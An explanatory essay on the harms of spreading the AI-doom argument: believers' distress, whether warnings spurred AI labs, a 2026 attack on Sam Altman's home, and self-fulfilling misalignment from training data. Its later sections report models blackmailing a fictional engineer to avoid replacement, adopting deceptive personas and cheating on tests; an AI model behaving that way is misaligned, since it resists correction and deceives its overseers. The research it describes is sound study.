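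Even if believers were vulnerable beforehand, that would not clear the argument of causing harm. Peanuts hurt only people with an allergy, but it is still the peanut that hurts them. Asharq Al-Awsat describes a mother of three in New Hampshire with obsessive-compulsive disorder who thought about AI almost without pause for several days. She had just read the latest predictions of doom and learned that people were using AI to make sexual images of others without their consent. Her disorder had existed long before, but what she read set off the episode. (Which of the two pieces of news did more of the damage is anyone's guess.)

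Isolation is another possible source of harm. A coach who works with people in AI safety found that many of them could not talk about their work to anyone outside it. When they tried, they either spent twenty minutes explaining alignment or were immediately reassured that somebody must have it under control. Explaining it to a therapist may take up most of a session. The coach has a professional interest in the problem and, lacking data, admits to reasoning by analogy, mainly with climate scientists. But others describe similar experiences. One campaigner who had gone home to Philadelphia thought it was "crazymaking" even to think about the subject outside a few centres such as the San Francisco Bay Area, because so few people elsewhere understood. In a survey of people pursuing AI safety careers in Australia and New Zealand, where the field is small, two-thirds felt lonely or disconnected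 at least sometimes.

If isolation causes the harm, believers should feel better in each other's company, but Valentine's theory predicts that they will often feel worse. Both could be true, depending on the company. Valentine's example of what helped him is a man at a retreat who didn't follow what he was saying about humanity's problems, but noticed that he was upset and offered him a hug. Valentine cried and felt better. Someone who agreed with him and added more reasons for despair might have helped less.

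If the belief itself causes the harm, people's moods should worsen as they come to expect superintelligence sooner and improve as they come to expect it later. Two replies to Valentine give conflicting evidence on this. One man who has worked very hard on such problems since about 2015 wrote that his depressed spells had little to do with how much time he thought was left and more to do with where he was working. But a writer of *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, found it "really nice, psychologically" that his forecasts were getting longer again, which they had not done between 2020 and 2024. This suggests that the belief affected his mood at least.

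The argument therefore probably does distress some people, especially those who already tend to worry or have no one to talk to. It is unknown how much of the strain believers would feel anyway, with the same temperament and friends, if they were focused on a different subject.

### How long the distress lasts

People get used to a lot of bad news. The best evidence on whether they get used to news like the arguments for AI doom comes from medical studies in which researchers told healthy people their risk of diseases that doctors could not prevent or cure.

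Green, Roberts and colleagues reported the main results of the REVEAL trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009. They recruited 162 healthy adults who each had a parent with Alzheimer's disease, and tested them for a variant of the APOE gene that raises the risk of the disease. They randomly assigned 111 participants to learn their result and 51 not to, then measured everyone's mood six weeks, six months and a year later. Average anxiety over the year was 4.5 in the group that learned its results and 4.4 in the group that didn't, on a scale that goes up to 63. Average depression scores were 8.8 and 8.7. Participants who learned that they carried the variant were no more anxious or depressed, on average, than those who weren't told their result, but they felt more distress about the test itself than those who learned that they didn't carry it. Participants who were most anxious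 or depressed before the test tended to be so afterwards.

Huntington's disease is a harder case, because nearly everyone who inherits the faulty gene and lives long enough will develop the disease and die of it. In a Canadian study published in 1992, Wiggins and colleagues followed 135 at-risk people for a year. The genetic test indicated a higher risk than before for 37 of them and a lower risk for 58. The other 40 had either declined the test or received an uninformative result. The people who got bad news were no more distressed at any follow-up than they had been before the test, and after a year they were less depressed than the 40 who still didn't know. The study was not randomized, and people who choose to be tested may be better able to bear the result than people who decline.

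Rare but severe harms can be hidden by an average. A worldwide count in 1999 covered 4,527 people who had taken the Huntington's test. Of these, 44, or about 1%, later killed themselves, attempted suicide or needed psychiatric hospital care. All five who died by suicide already had signs of the disease, so they were coping with more than the test result. But a harm that affects one person in a hundred would matter for an argument that reaches millions, even if the typical reader were fine within months.

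The woman with the unopened link might take some comfort from these studies, but her situation differs from the volunteers'. They had a parent or other relative with the disease, so they had already lived with the fear for years, and the test only raised or lowered it. The researchers in REVEAL turned away people with severe anxiety or depression, and counsellors explained the results to the rest. Someone who comes across the doom argument on her phone may never have thought of it before, and has no counsellor. If the argument is right, her friends' children are in danger too. A gene puts only one family at risk, and a parent who carries it can still hope that a cure will be found in the children's generation.

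More importantly, the volunteers got an answer that didn't change, whereas a believer in the doom argument gets a new estimate whenever a laboratory releases a model or a researcher resigns. Valentine compares the mood of his community to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever without getting any higher. He thinks fear helps people escape a burning house but is ruinous in a house that sinks into quicksand over decades, because nobody can stay alarmed for that long without wearing out. In the Huntington's study, the people who fared worst after a year were the ones left in doubt, and no test can tell anyone whether AI doom is coming. The medical evidence is therefore reassuring about how people cope with a settled fact, but much less so about how they cope with a dispute that may last for decades.

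### What the belief makes possible

Distress might be worth it if it moved people to do something useful. The best-known criticism of doom talk is that it discourages them instead. Yann LeCun and François Chollet made this criticism while they still worked at Meta and Google respectively, well before the warnings of September 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, they were responding to messages from the chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. One member had trouble sleeping and eating, and others wrote of months of grief or of panic about saving their families. LeCun accepted that fear can spur people to look for solutions, but thought these prophecies made them feel that no solution existed, so they "just get depressed and give up".

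The messages support the first half of LeCun's charge better than the second. They came from people who had joined a campaign, which suggests they had not given up. LeCun later complained that a small number of radicals had too much influence on regulators, and people passively awaiting their fate would be unlikely to have such influence. His charge of passivity may be truer of the larger number who read the headlines and have no campaign to join. The sociologist Sherry Turkle sees a parallel with depression over climate change, in which people sense that something is deeply wrong but feel that acting would be futile, according to The Week.

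The same text can distress some readers and motivate others. In a LessWrong post on April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky announced a new MIRI strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, so people should try to help it die with a little more dignity, which they would earn by improving the odds of survival, however poor. Some readers took a while to work out whether he meant it. One reader disliked the post, thought it would make nobody happier or more productive, and felt they were going crazy when they saw how many others had upvoted it. Another concluded from the post, and from a research report they considered unworkable, that nobody had a plan, so they resolved to try to solve alignment themselves and set aside four days to see whether they had any chance of making progress. A third decided that the problem could not be left to the experts,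 and was rather pleased at the thought of living to see a utopia.

Several of the gloomier commenters predicted how the post would affect other people, while the readers it had moved to act were describing themselves. This might suggest that people overestimate the harm, though anyone the post had crushed was unlikely to comment. The benefit is also uncertain, since four days of thinking about alignment is not yet a contribution to solving it. Another forum user described a steadier benefit. Part of them worried that the whole community shared a mental illness, but the calmer and more grounded they felt, the more they thought that acknowledging the risk was the healthiest thing they did.

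A larger study makes general helplessness look less likely. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a survey of 1,409 American adults by Matthew Billet and colleagues, in which nearly one in three expected the world to end within their lifetime. The researchers also asked each person about one kind of global danger, such as nuclear war, pandemics or technological threats including unregulated AI. People who thought the end was near judged these dangers more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures against them, such as spending a huge share of the national budget. This held even when the researchers controlled for neuroticism. Those who expected God to bring about the end were less willing. According to the doom argument, humans are to blame and could still change course, so this evidence suggests that its believers should lean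 towards action. However, supporting government spending in a survey takes less effort than acting oneself, and the study can't show that the beliefs caused the answers. Many respondents also had religious reasons to welcome the end, which AI doom does not offer.

Some people do act on the belief in ways that might hurt them. Chollet sometimes heard from people so sure that AI would kill them within ten or twenty years that they had stopped saving for retirement, as one of the woman's two friends has done. He also heard from people who had stopped because they expected AI to bring abundance by then. Giving up a pension, unlike losing sleep, harms the believer only if they live to need the money. Someone who shares the median researcher's estimate of 10% probably will. Even at 50% it seems wise to keep paying in, because saving needlessly means missing some holidays, whereas surviving without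 savings may mean twenty years of poverty.

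## Whether spreading the argument leads others to do harm

The doom argument might lead people to harm others, whereas a believer who stops paying into a pension mainly hurts himself. Critics and some believers worry that warnings about superintelligence make AI look so powerful that people set out to build it, an attention hazard in Bostrom's terms. They also worry that someone who expects extinction will feel entitled to attack the people he holds responsible.

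### How the warnings reached the founders

The worry that the argument leads people to build superintelligence depends on four claims: the argument convinces people that superintelligence is possible; some of them then try to build it, or pay others to; superintelligence therefore arrives sooner, or in worse conditions, than it otherwise would; and the resulting harm outweighs the good the warnings do. The early history of DeepMind and OpenAI is relevant mostly to the first two claims.

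Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" and put the chance of human extinction soon after human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". People worried about AI also helped DeepMind find money. According to Cade Metz's history *Genius Makers* (2021), Hassabis and Legg got to know Peter Thiel through a conference run by MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Thiel was a major donor to the institute and became one of DeepMind's first backers.

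DeepMind got an investor through people who were worried about AI, but neither Hassabis nor Legg got the idea of building intelligent machines from their warnings. Hassabis had wanted to build them since he designed computer games as a teenager, and Legg was working at an AI start-up around 2000, years before LessWrong existed.

The warnings did more to bring about OpenAI. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014, and in August Musk recommended it on Twitter, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The following February, Altman also recommended the book on his blog, where he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May 2015 he emailed Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway,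 he wanted someone other than Google, which by then owned DeepMind, to do it first. He and Musk announced OpenAI that December. The public announcement was milder than the email and didn't mention extinction, only that human-level AI could greatly benefit society, or greatly damage it if people built or used it incorrectly.

The emails became public through Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. They are better evidence than later recollections, but Altman was writing to Musk, who was very rich and whose fears were well known. Musk alleged that Altman had echoed those fears only to win him over. The trial didn't settle that allegation. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late.

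Taken at face value, Altman's email suggests that he feared superintelligence, believed that nobody could stop it, and concluded that the safest course was to build it before someone worse did. It doesn't sound as if the warnings had tempted him with power. Others reasoned similarly. In 2017 two more of OpenAI's founders wrote to Musk that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) In 2021 Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic. So two of the leading AI companies each began partly as a precaution against an earlier one. Someone who accepted the doom argument but believed that governments could halt development would have had much less reason to start such a company.

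### What people at MIRI made of it

In 2023, Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funded, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. He also suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He thought a spirit of cooperation had begun to form, and that Musk replaced it with a contest over who would own the technology. He was criticizing Musk more than MIRI's own outreach. Someone who took part in the early efforts to spread the argument was more self-critical, writing on a forum that telling people about the risk had at first seemed certain to help safety more than it helped those building AI. In retrospect they were far from sure that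 it had, and they were moderately pessimistic about any future outreach that wasn't carefully targeted. They gave *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about swarms of killer drones, as an example of a bad campaign. Most of the alignment people they talked to thought it had probably alienated the military without clearly delaying anything.

MIRI nevertheless announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and communication ahead of research, because it doubted that alignment research would succeed in time and thought the public had become more willing to listen. The two verdicts are compatible because the audience had changed. In 2010 the people most likely to hear the argument were programmers and investors who could start an AI company. By 2024 most of the audience were voters and officials who could not, and anyone who wanted to start one had already seen from ChatGPT what AI could do.

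The argument has also led at least one person to give up on building superintelligence and oppose it. Yudkowsky helped set up MIRI in 2000 to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, but turned against the plan as he worked out what might go wrong. Nobody has counted how many people the argument has led to try to build superintelligence, or how many it has led to oppose it.

### Whether the companies would have arisen anyway

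The third claim in the chain is the weakest. If others would have built the same systems at the same time, the warnings did no harm by attracting Altman and Musk.

Much of the field grew without help from the doom argument. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two consumer graphics cards, and within months Google had outbid Baidu and Microsoft for their tiny company. Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013 under LeCun, who was not motivated by fear of extinction. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Computing was also getting cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that the computation a dollar buys on graphics chips doubles about every two and a half years. At that rate, a company that started five years later could have trained the same model for about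 a quarter of the price. Once a model could write a usable computer program, companies could make plenty of money from it.

The warnings therefore seem unlikely to have determined whether anyone would build powerful AI, but they may have affected when. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021 but kept it from the general public, and rushed out a competitor only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People who worried about alignment had contributed directly to ChatGPT. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues developed a way of training AI systems on human preferences, as a step towards alignment, and OpenAI later used a version of it to make its language models helpful enough to sell. Without OpenAI, good chatbots might have reached the public a year or several years later, though this is a guess that nobody can check.

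For someone who believes the argument, it matters a great deal if AI arrives even a few years sooner. One alignment researcher thought alignment had about a 30% chance of success, and that chance is presumably lower if researchers have less time. Someone who thinks alignment will be easy can see the earlier arrival as a way to get the benefits sooner.

Some people excuse the warnings by saying that AI would have come anyway, which is the same reason Altman gave for founding OpenAI. If AI was coming at the same speed regardless, neither the company nor the warnings that led to it did much harm. If OpenAI did start a race, some of the blame belongs to whatever persuaded its founders to start the company. It would be inconsistent to attribute the whole effect to the company and none of it to the warnings.

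The dates help show whether the argument led people to found AI companies. If it did, the founders should have made their plans after they encountered it, and for reasons that depended on it. OpenAI fits, since Altman recommended Bostrom's book in February and proposed the laboratory in May. DeepMind mostly doesn't, because Hassabis wanted to build AI before he encountered the argument. To show that the argument also brought superintelligence nearer, we would need to know what Google would have done without a rival.

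### The same argument as a case for restraint

Some believers think that persuading people of AI's power is dangerous in itself. A forum user noticed that many technically minded friends dismissed the risks of AI because they dismissed its capabilities. The only thing that occasionally changed a friend's mind was trying a good AI coding tool. But many who changed their minds still didn't think through the consequences, and the user suspected that people who really believe in AGI almost inevitably want to build it. This is one person's impression, and the friends were persuaded of AI's power by a product rather than by the doom argument. By 2026, AI companies' products probably do more to convince people of AI's power than any warning does.

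The full argument also gives a reason not to build superintelligence. A general who is tempted by its power but accepts that nobody can control its goals has reason to want nobody to have it, since it would kill its owners along with everyone else. MIRI's proposed international agreement depends on this reasoning. But a government that puts the risk at 5% may still decide the risk is worth taking, and one that expects others to cheat may reason, as Altman did in 2015, that someone will build it anyway, so it is better not to let a rival do so first.

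In 2026 the heads of several laboratories used the argument in this second way. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) cites a post in which Anthropic called for slowing AI development worldwide to avoid "humans losing control over AI systems". Amodei went further in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for a slower pace and proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and that Musk posted "Dario is right".

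All three men had helped found AI companies while warning about what AI might do. A critic can say that the warnings produced three more competitors, and a defender can reply that these competitors are willing to ask for a slower race. The critic has the stronger case so far, because a company can ask for a slower race without slowing down itself. Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators whatever others did, but made a slower pace depend on agreement with its rivals. Still, company heads who had never taken the argument seriously would have had little reason to ask for one.

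### Attacks and threats

The case for the second harm rests largely on one event. Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to a gate and hurt nobody. Police soon arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters. Security staff there reported him saying that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside.

His alleged motive is unusually well documented. In Villalobos (2026), *Criminal Complaint*, an FBI agent describes a document that police found on him. One part, titled "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction", discussed the danger of AI to humanity. Another listed the names and addresses of people who ran or invested in AI companies. In it he allegedly wrote that since he was going to advocate killing, he "must lead by example". He had also had some contact with groups that oppose AI. PauseAI's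 *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) acknowledges that he joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one that they found ambiguous. Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that he also asked on the forum of another group, Stop AI, whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told that it would.

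None of this has yet been proven in court. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) notes that the law presumes him innocent. Prosecutors said they would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials. His lawyer blames acute psychosis and says he is now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

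Other incidents have a weaker connection with the doom argument, or none. Two days after the attack, police arrested two people near Altman's home for negligently firing a gun. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* counts this as a second attempt to target him and blames the same ideas for both. But according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that the shooting had nothing to do with Altman. Three days before the attack, someone reportedly shot at the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note reading "no data centers". A data centre had been approved in the councilman's district, and people object to data centres for many reasons besides fear of extinction.

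AI companies have received repeated threats. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes a man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby on 15 April and told a guard that one of its executives was "going to be killed". He said that he needed to warn someone, and nobody was hurt or arrested. Another man, who had applied to Anthropic under a false name, allegedly threatened employees' children over something he accused the company of stealing. Wired reported that in November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after a threat the company attributed to someone formerly associated with Stop AI. That case may be more closely connected to the doom argument, since Stop AI campaigns against advanced AI. The group says it removed its co-founders that year over provocative statements about violence.

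Some desperate acts endanger only the people who commit them. In September 2025, for example, protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind to ask the companies to stop.

### Whether the premises license violence

The Dossier accepts that the leading believers are sincere when they condemn violence, but argues that their premises give them no right to condemn it. It claims that if AI is about to kill everyone, no moral framework, least of all utilitarianism, permits a person to stop at op-eds and conference speeches: "The larger the harm, the more extreme the justified response." Some people sympathetic to the movement also see the difficulty. One forum user, who was not calling for violence, thought it inconsistent for people with a very high p(doom) not even to discuss violence, since anything that reduced the danger would seem worth doing.

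The Dossier's inference leaves out a step. Let *V* be the value of humanity's survival, *d* the change that an attack would make to the probability of survival, and *H* the harm to the victims. A utilitarian would approve of the attack only if

*d* × *V* > *H*.

If attacks make survival less likely, *d* is negative, and a larger *V* makes the attacks worse. A person who thinks everyone's life is at stake then has more reason to oppose violence than someone who thinks less is at stake. The dispute should therefore be about *d*, the effect of attacks on the chance of survival.

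People who believe the argument for AI doom give several reasons to think that violence would hurt their cause or, at best, have no effect. According to a summary by Askwho Casts AI, Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argues that stopping a single company, researcher or country's data centres would not change the overall course, and that only an international treaty can. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reports two more reasons. The AI researcher David Krueger expects terrorism to discredit the movement and justify crackdowns on dissent. Soares thinks that when someone kills for a cause, leaders feel like cowards if they then support it.

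These predictions are plausible but not certain. The Stanford sociologist Doug McAdam told Duffy that history shows radical outbursts can make a movement's moderates more credible, and that the movement against AI was gaining leverage even as people criticised its fringe. If he is right, an attack might help the cause even while campaigners condemn it. If it did, a believer whose only objection to violence is that it doesn't work would have no reason left to oppose it.

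Mowshowitz avoids this by adding that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective". A utilitarian can reach nearly the same rule by asking who else would use the exception. Many Americans told Billet and colleagues that they expected to see the world end, but they blame different causes, and most of them must be wrong. If everyone who sincerely expected the end were allowed to kill to prevent it, they would murder a great many people and probably not save the world. A believer might reply that his case is different because his argument is sound, but all the others would say the same about theirs.

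Critics also point to Yudkowsky's support for air strikes on data centres that break an agreed limit. He doesn't claim to be a pacifist. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* opens with a remark by the humorist P. J. O'Rourke that all taxation depends in the end on a gun, then distinguishes force used to uphold a law from violence by individuals. The distinction is easy to defend in outline. A government that signs a treaty announces in advance what it will do and to whom, and anyone can stay safe by obeying, whereas a man with a list of home addresses gives his victims no such choice. But a strike on another nuclear power's data centre could still start a war and kill far more people than any lone attacker.

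### Belief, illness and other grievances

After the attack, people disagreed about how far the warnings were to blame. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. His colleague Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment, objected to treating every critic as a doomer who should keep quiet, though he softened his view of Lehane's remarks after reading them in full. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch thought that activism by non-experts now added little, because experts were already discussing the risk, and that it led to serious violence. Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked for calmer rhetoric (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*).

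Abrams makes a general case for restraint in what people say, arguing that those who expect an apocalypse tolerate more risk and are more willing to take extreme action. She cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans thought they were living in the end times, but the poll is evidence against her too, because hardly any of those people have attacked anyone. She also mentions Ted Kaczynski, who bombed people for nearly twenty years to bring down industrial society. He began in 1978, long before MIRI existed, so hatred of technology can evidently turn violent without the argument for AI doom.

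In the Texan's case, the belief and the illness may both have played a part. His parents told the Associated Press that his mental health problems had begun only recently, but he had joined PauseAI's server about two years before. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* reports that his posts hardened over time, until he wrote that it was "time to actually act". If both accounts are accurate, he was interested in the risk for a long time without hurting anyone. Perhaps he lost his restraint because of the illness and chose his target because of the belief. Without the argument, he might have attacked someone else, or nobody. Medical evidence at a trial could help, especially if it showed whether he still expects extinction and still wants to act now that he is being treated.

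One case can't show how often the belief leads to violence, but the number of believers gives some idea. In Politico's poll, 17% of American adults were almost certain of AI doom, which would be about 45 million people. Even if the true number were a tenth of that, more than four million people would hold the belief, and official documents clearly connect it with one attack. Some of the worst approval of that attack came from an Instagram comment section that, as Mowshowitz points out, had no connection with AI safety. The commenters sounded to him like those who had cheered the killing of a health-insurance executive.

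Even if attacks are rare, a single successful one might kill many people. The headlines of September 2026 put the argument in front of far more people than ever before, so they offer a rough test. If attacks by people who fear extinction rise afterwards but attacks over jobs and data centres do not, that would be evidence that spreading the argument is to blame. If all of these attacks rise together, general anger at AI companies is the more likely cause.

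PauseAI thinks silence would make things worse, because frightened people without a peaceful movement to join would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. The Texan's case doesn't fit either side's argument well, since the movement's discussions may have fed his fear, but its moderators also gave him a warning, and he took part in none of its campaigns.

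## Whether writing about AI doom makes AI systems worse

Language models learn from arguments for AI doom, along with many novels and research papers in which an AI deceives people and takes over. If the models pick up that behaviour, which would be an information system hazard in Bostrom's terms, the warnings will have helped to cause the harm they describe.

The worry has three steps. First, in pretraining, a company trains a model to predict the next word across a vast collection of text. To predict stories about Napoleon, the model has to learn how Napoleon behaves, and to predict stories about AIs, it has to learn how AIs behave in them. Second, in later training, the company uses example conversations and rewards to turn the model into a helpful assistant, and tells it that it is an AI. Third, in situations that the later training didn't cover, the model may fall back on what it learned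 about AIs in pretraining, including that they scheme.

The first two steps are fairly certain. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports how often the phrase "as an AI language model" appears in several collections of training text. It never appears in the Pile, a pretraining collection of 383 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but appears 2,664 times per billion tokens in a collection used for later training. In pretraining text, AI is mostly a character that people describe. The third step is less certain. Reading hundreds of murder mysteries teaches people a lot about poison but hardly ever leads them to poison anyone. But a language model learned to produce text by imitating it, so the text it is trained on might influence its behavior more.

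### Turner's hypothesis

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made the idea widely known in March 2025. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, written as TurnTrout (2025), he argued that a model trained to predict blog posts about AIs with bad goals is more likely to adopt bad goals, an effect called self-fulfilling misalignment.

There was already some evidence that models can adopt behaviour described in their training data. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that a company called Latent makes a chatbot called Pangolin, and that Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Something similar happened with Claude 4, a commercial model. Anthropic reported that it sometimes took on the persona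 of a deceptive AI during training, probably because it had learned from transcripts that safety researchers had published. Anthropic had to take extra measures to remove the behaviour.

Turner also noticed that real systems misbehave much as people on forums had predicted. The forum writers may have been right, researchers may find only what they look for, or the models may have learned the behaviour from the forums. Turner told Transformer that the hypothesis was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

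### Training models on different accounts of AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). They trained each model on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary text. For another, they used a list of keywords to remove most documents that mentioned AI, which came to about 9% of the pretraining text. For the remaining two, they kept the ordinary text and added artificial documents, such as news articles and film summaries, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs misbehaved in the documents added for one model and behaved well in those added for the other. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text.

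The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The misalignment score is the percentage of questions on which the model picks the bad option. Another AI wrote 2,671 of the questions based on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the added documents covered the same scenarios as these questions. It wrote the other 1,503 based on a textbook, and the researchers made no documents for those.

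| Training text | Article questions, before later training | Textbook questions, before later training | Article questions, after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The final column gives scores after all four models had the same later training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

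Accounts of good behaviour had a large effect, most of which remained after later training. Accounts of bad behaviour had a small effect on the questions they were written for and none on the textbook questions. After later training, the model given these accounts of bad behaviour did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

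The timing of the bad accounts mattered, however. When the researchers added them only during the last tenth or so of the initial training, the score on article questions rose to 67%. After later training it was still 42%, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Bad accounts can therefore do lasting damage to a small model if many of them are added late in its initial training. But the company, rather than the people who write about AI doom, chooses the material used at that stage.

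The comparison between the first two rows matters most for the doom argument because it concerns text that people actually wrote. Removing that text lowered the score by 14 points. But the keyword list removed far more than warnings about extinction, including documents that mentioned OpenAI or large language models, and a news story about the ethics of military AI that opens with a robot for finding land mines. The result therefore can't show whether doom essays, killer-robot films or business news caused the drop.

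The 14-point gap may also overstate the effect. Random guessing would score 50%, so the ordinary model was not far from guessing. It also had the strongest tendency to choose an answer by its position, which pushes a score towards 50% when researchers average over both answer orders, as they did here. They trained only one model of each kind, so some of the gap could be chance.

An early forum version of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that a little further training on harmless material, such as Python exercises, made the ordinary model revert to its earlier misbehaviour. The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated this with more data, and they withdrew the result, concluding that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves".

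### What OpenAI and Anthropic found

Tice and colleagues' models are far smaller than commercial ones and can't carry out long tasks, so a preference for the bad option on a quiz might mean little in practice. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of their documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on 230,000 about misbehaving AIs, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason through math and coding problems, without any safety training that might have hidden a difference between them.

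On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. The pattern did not hold on more realistic tests. In chat tests, the copy trained on bad accounts usually did about as well as the copy trained on good ones, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. In tests where the model could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding tasks, the three had similar average scores. Perhaps training on accounts of misalignment of any kind helps a model recognise it. All three copies had already been trained on ordinary internet text, however, so the experiment shows only that adding more accounts made little difference. It can't show how a model would behave if its training had never included writing about dangerous AI.

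Anthropic reached a different view of its own model, Claude Opus 4, which in pre-release tests sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. Euronews (2026) quoted the company in May as saying that the original source of this behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil". Futurism's *Blame Game* described this as an attempt to blame humanity for the company's own product.

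In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that gaps in Anthropic's safety training were largely responsible for the model's behavior in the blackmail test. That training consisted mostly of chat, whereas in the test the model acted on its own with access to tools. They think the model responded to the test as if it were the start of a dramatic story and followed a pattern of how AIs behave in such stories, which it "most likely" learned from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that it was then drawing on a different character from the one Anthropic had trained.

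Kutasov and colleagues also found that training a model on documents about Anthropic's principles, together with stories about admirable AIs that didn't involve blackmail, cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This shows that good stories can help, but it is weak evidence that bad ones caused the problem, because good stories could help whatever the cause was. A better test would be to train the model again without the bad stories, which Anthropic doesn't report having done. Even if Anthropic's explanation is right, the main cause would be science fiction, which often depicted murderous computers long before MIRI existed.

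### How much one more warning matters

Each new essay on AI doom is a tiny share of what a model reads. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the accounts of misbehaving AIs came to about five billion tokens in pretraining alone, or nearly 40,000 books of ordinary length, and they raised the score by six points. Commercial models read trillions of tokens, so a writer who gave up the subject would change almost nothing. (This assumes that what matters is a text's share of the whole. If a fixed number of documents is enough however much else a model reads, individual writers would matter more, and nobody knows yet which is true.)

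Later training can also outweigh a great deal of pretraining. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, considers pretraining "a minority influence" on a model's overall alignment. Anthropic's results fit this view. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehaviour on a set of tests from 22% to about 1% by training a model on conversations in which it advised people facing ethical dilemmas. The conversations totalled three million tokens, about the length of two dozen books.

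Some people think the hypothesis misses the main danger. A science-fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article argued that fictional AIs resist shutdown for the same reason real ones would, which is step four of the doom argument. If that step is right, a sufficiently capable system would work out that reason without reading about it, and keeping the subject out of its training data would at best delay this.

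If models misbehave mainly because they imitate bad examples, companies can give them better examples, and AI doom is less likely than MIRI thinks. If models would misbehave anyway, critics can't blame doomers' warnings for making AI dangerous. The warnings do most harm in an intermediate case, where imitation causes an early system to misbehave, better training data would have prevented it, and nobody corrects it in time.

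### Changing what models read

Companies could filter writing about AI doom out of their training data. This is crude, as the land-mine robot shows, and a model that knows nothing about misalignment would be little use for research on preventing it. It makes more sense to leave the doom argument in and remove only the details of how researchers monitor AI. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, would remove discussions of security measures, so that a misaligned AI would have to work out for itself how to evade them and would be more likely to make a mistake that gives it away.

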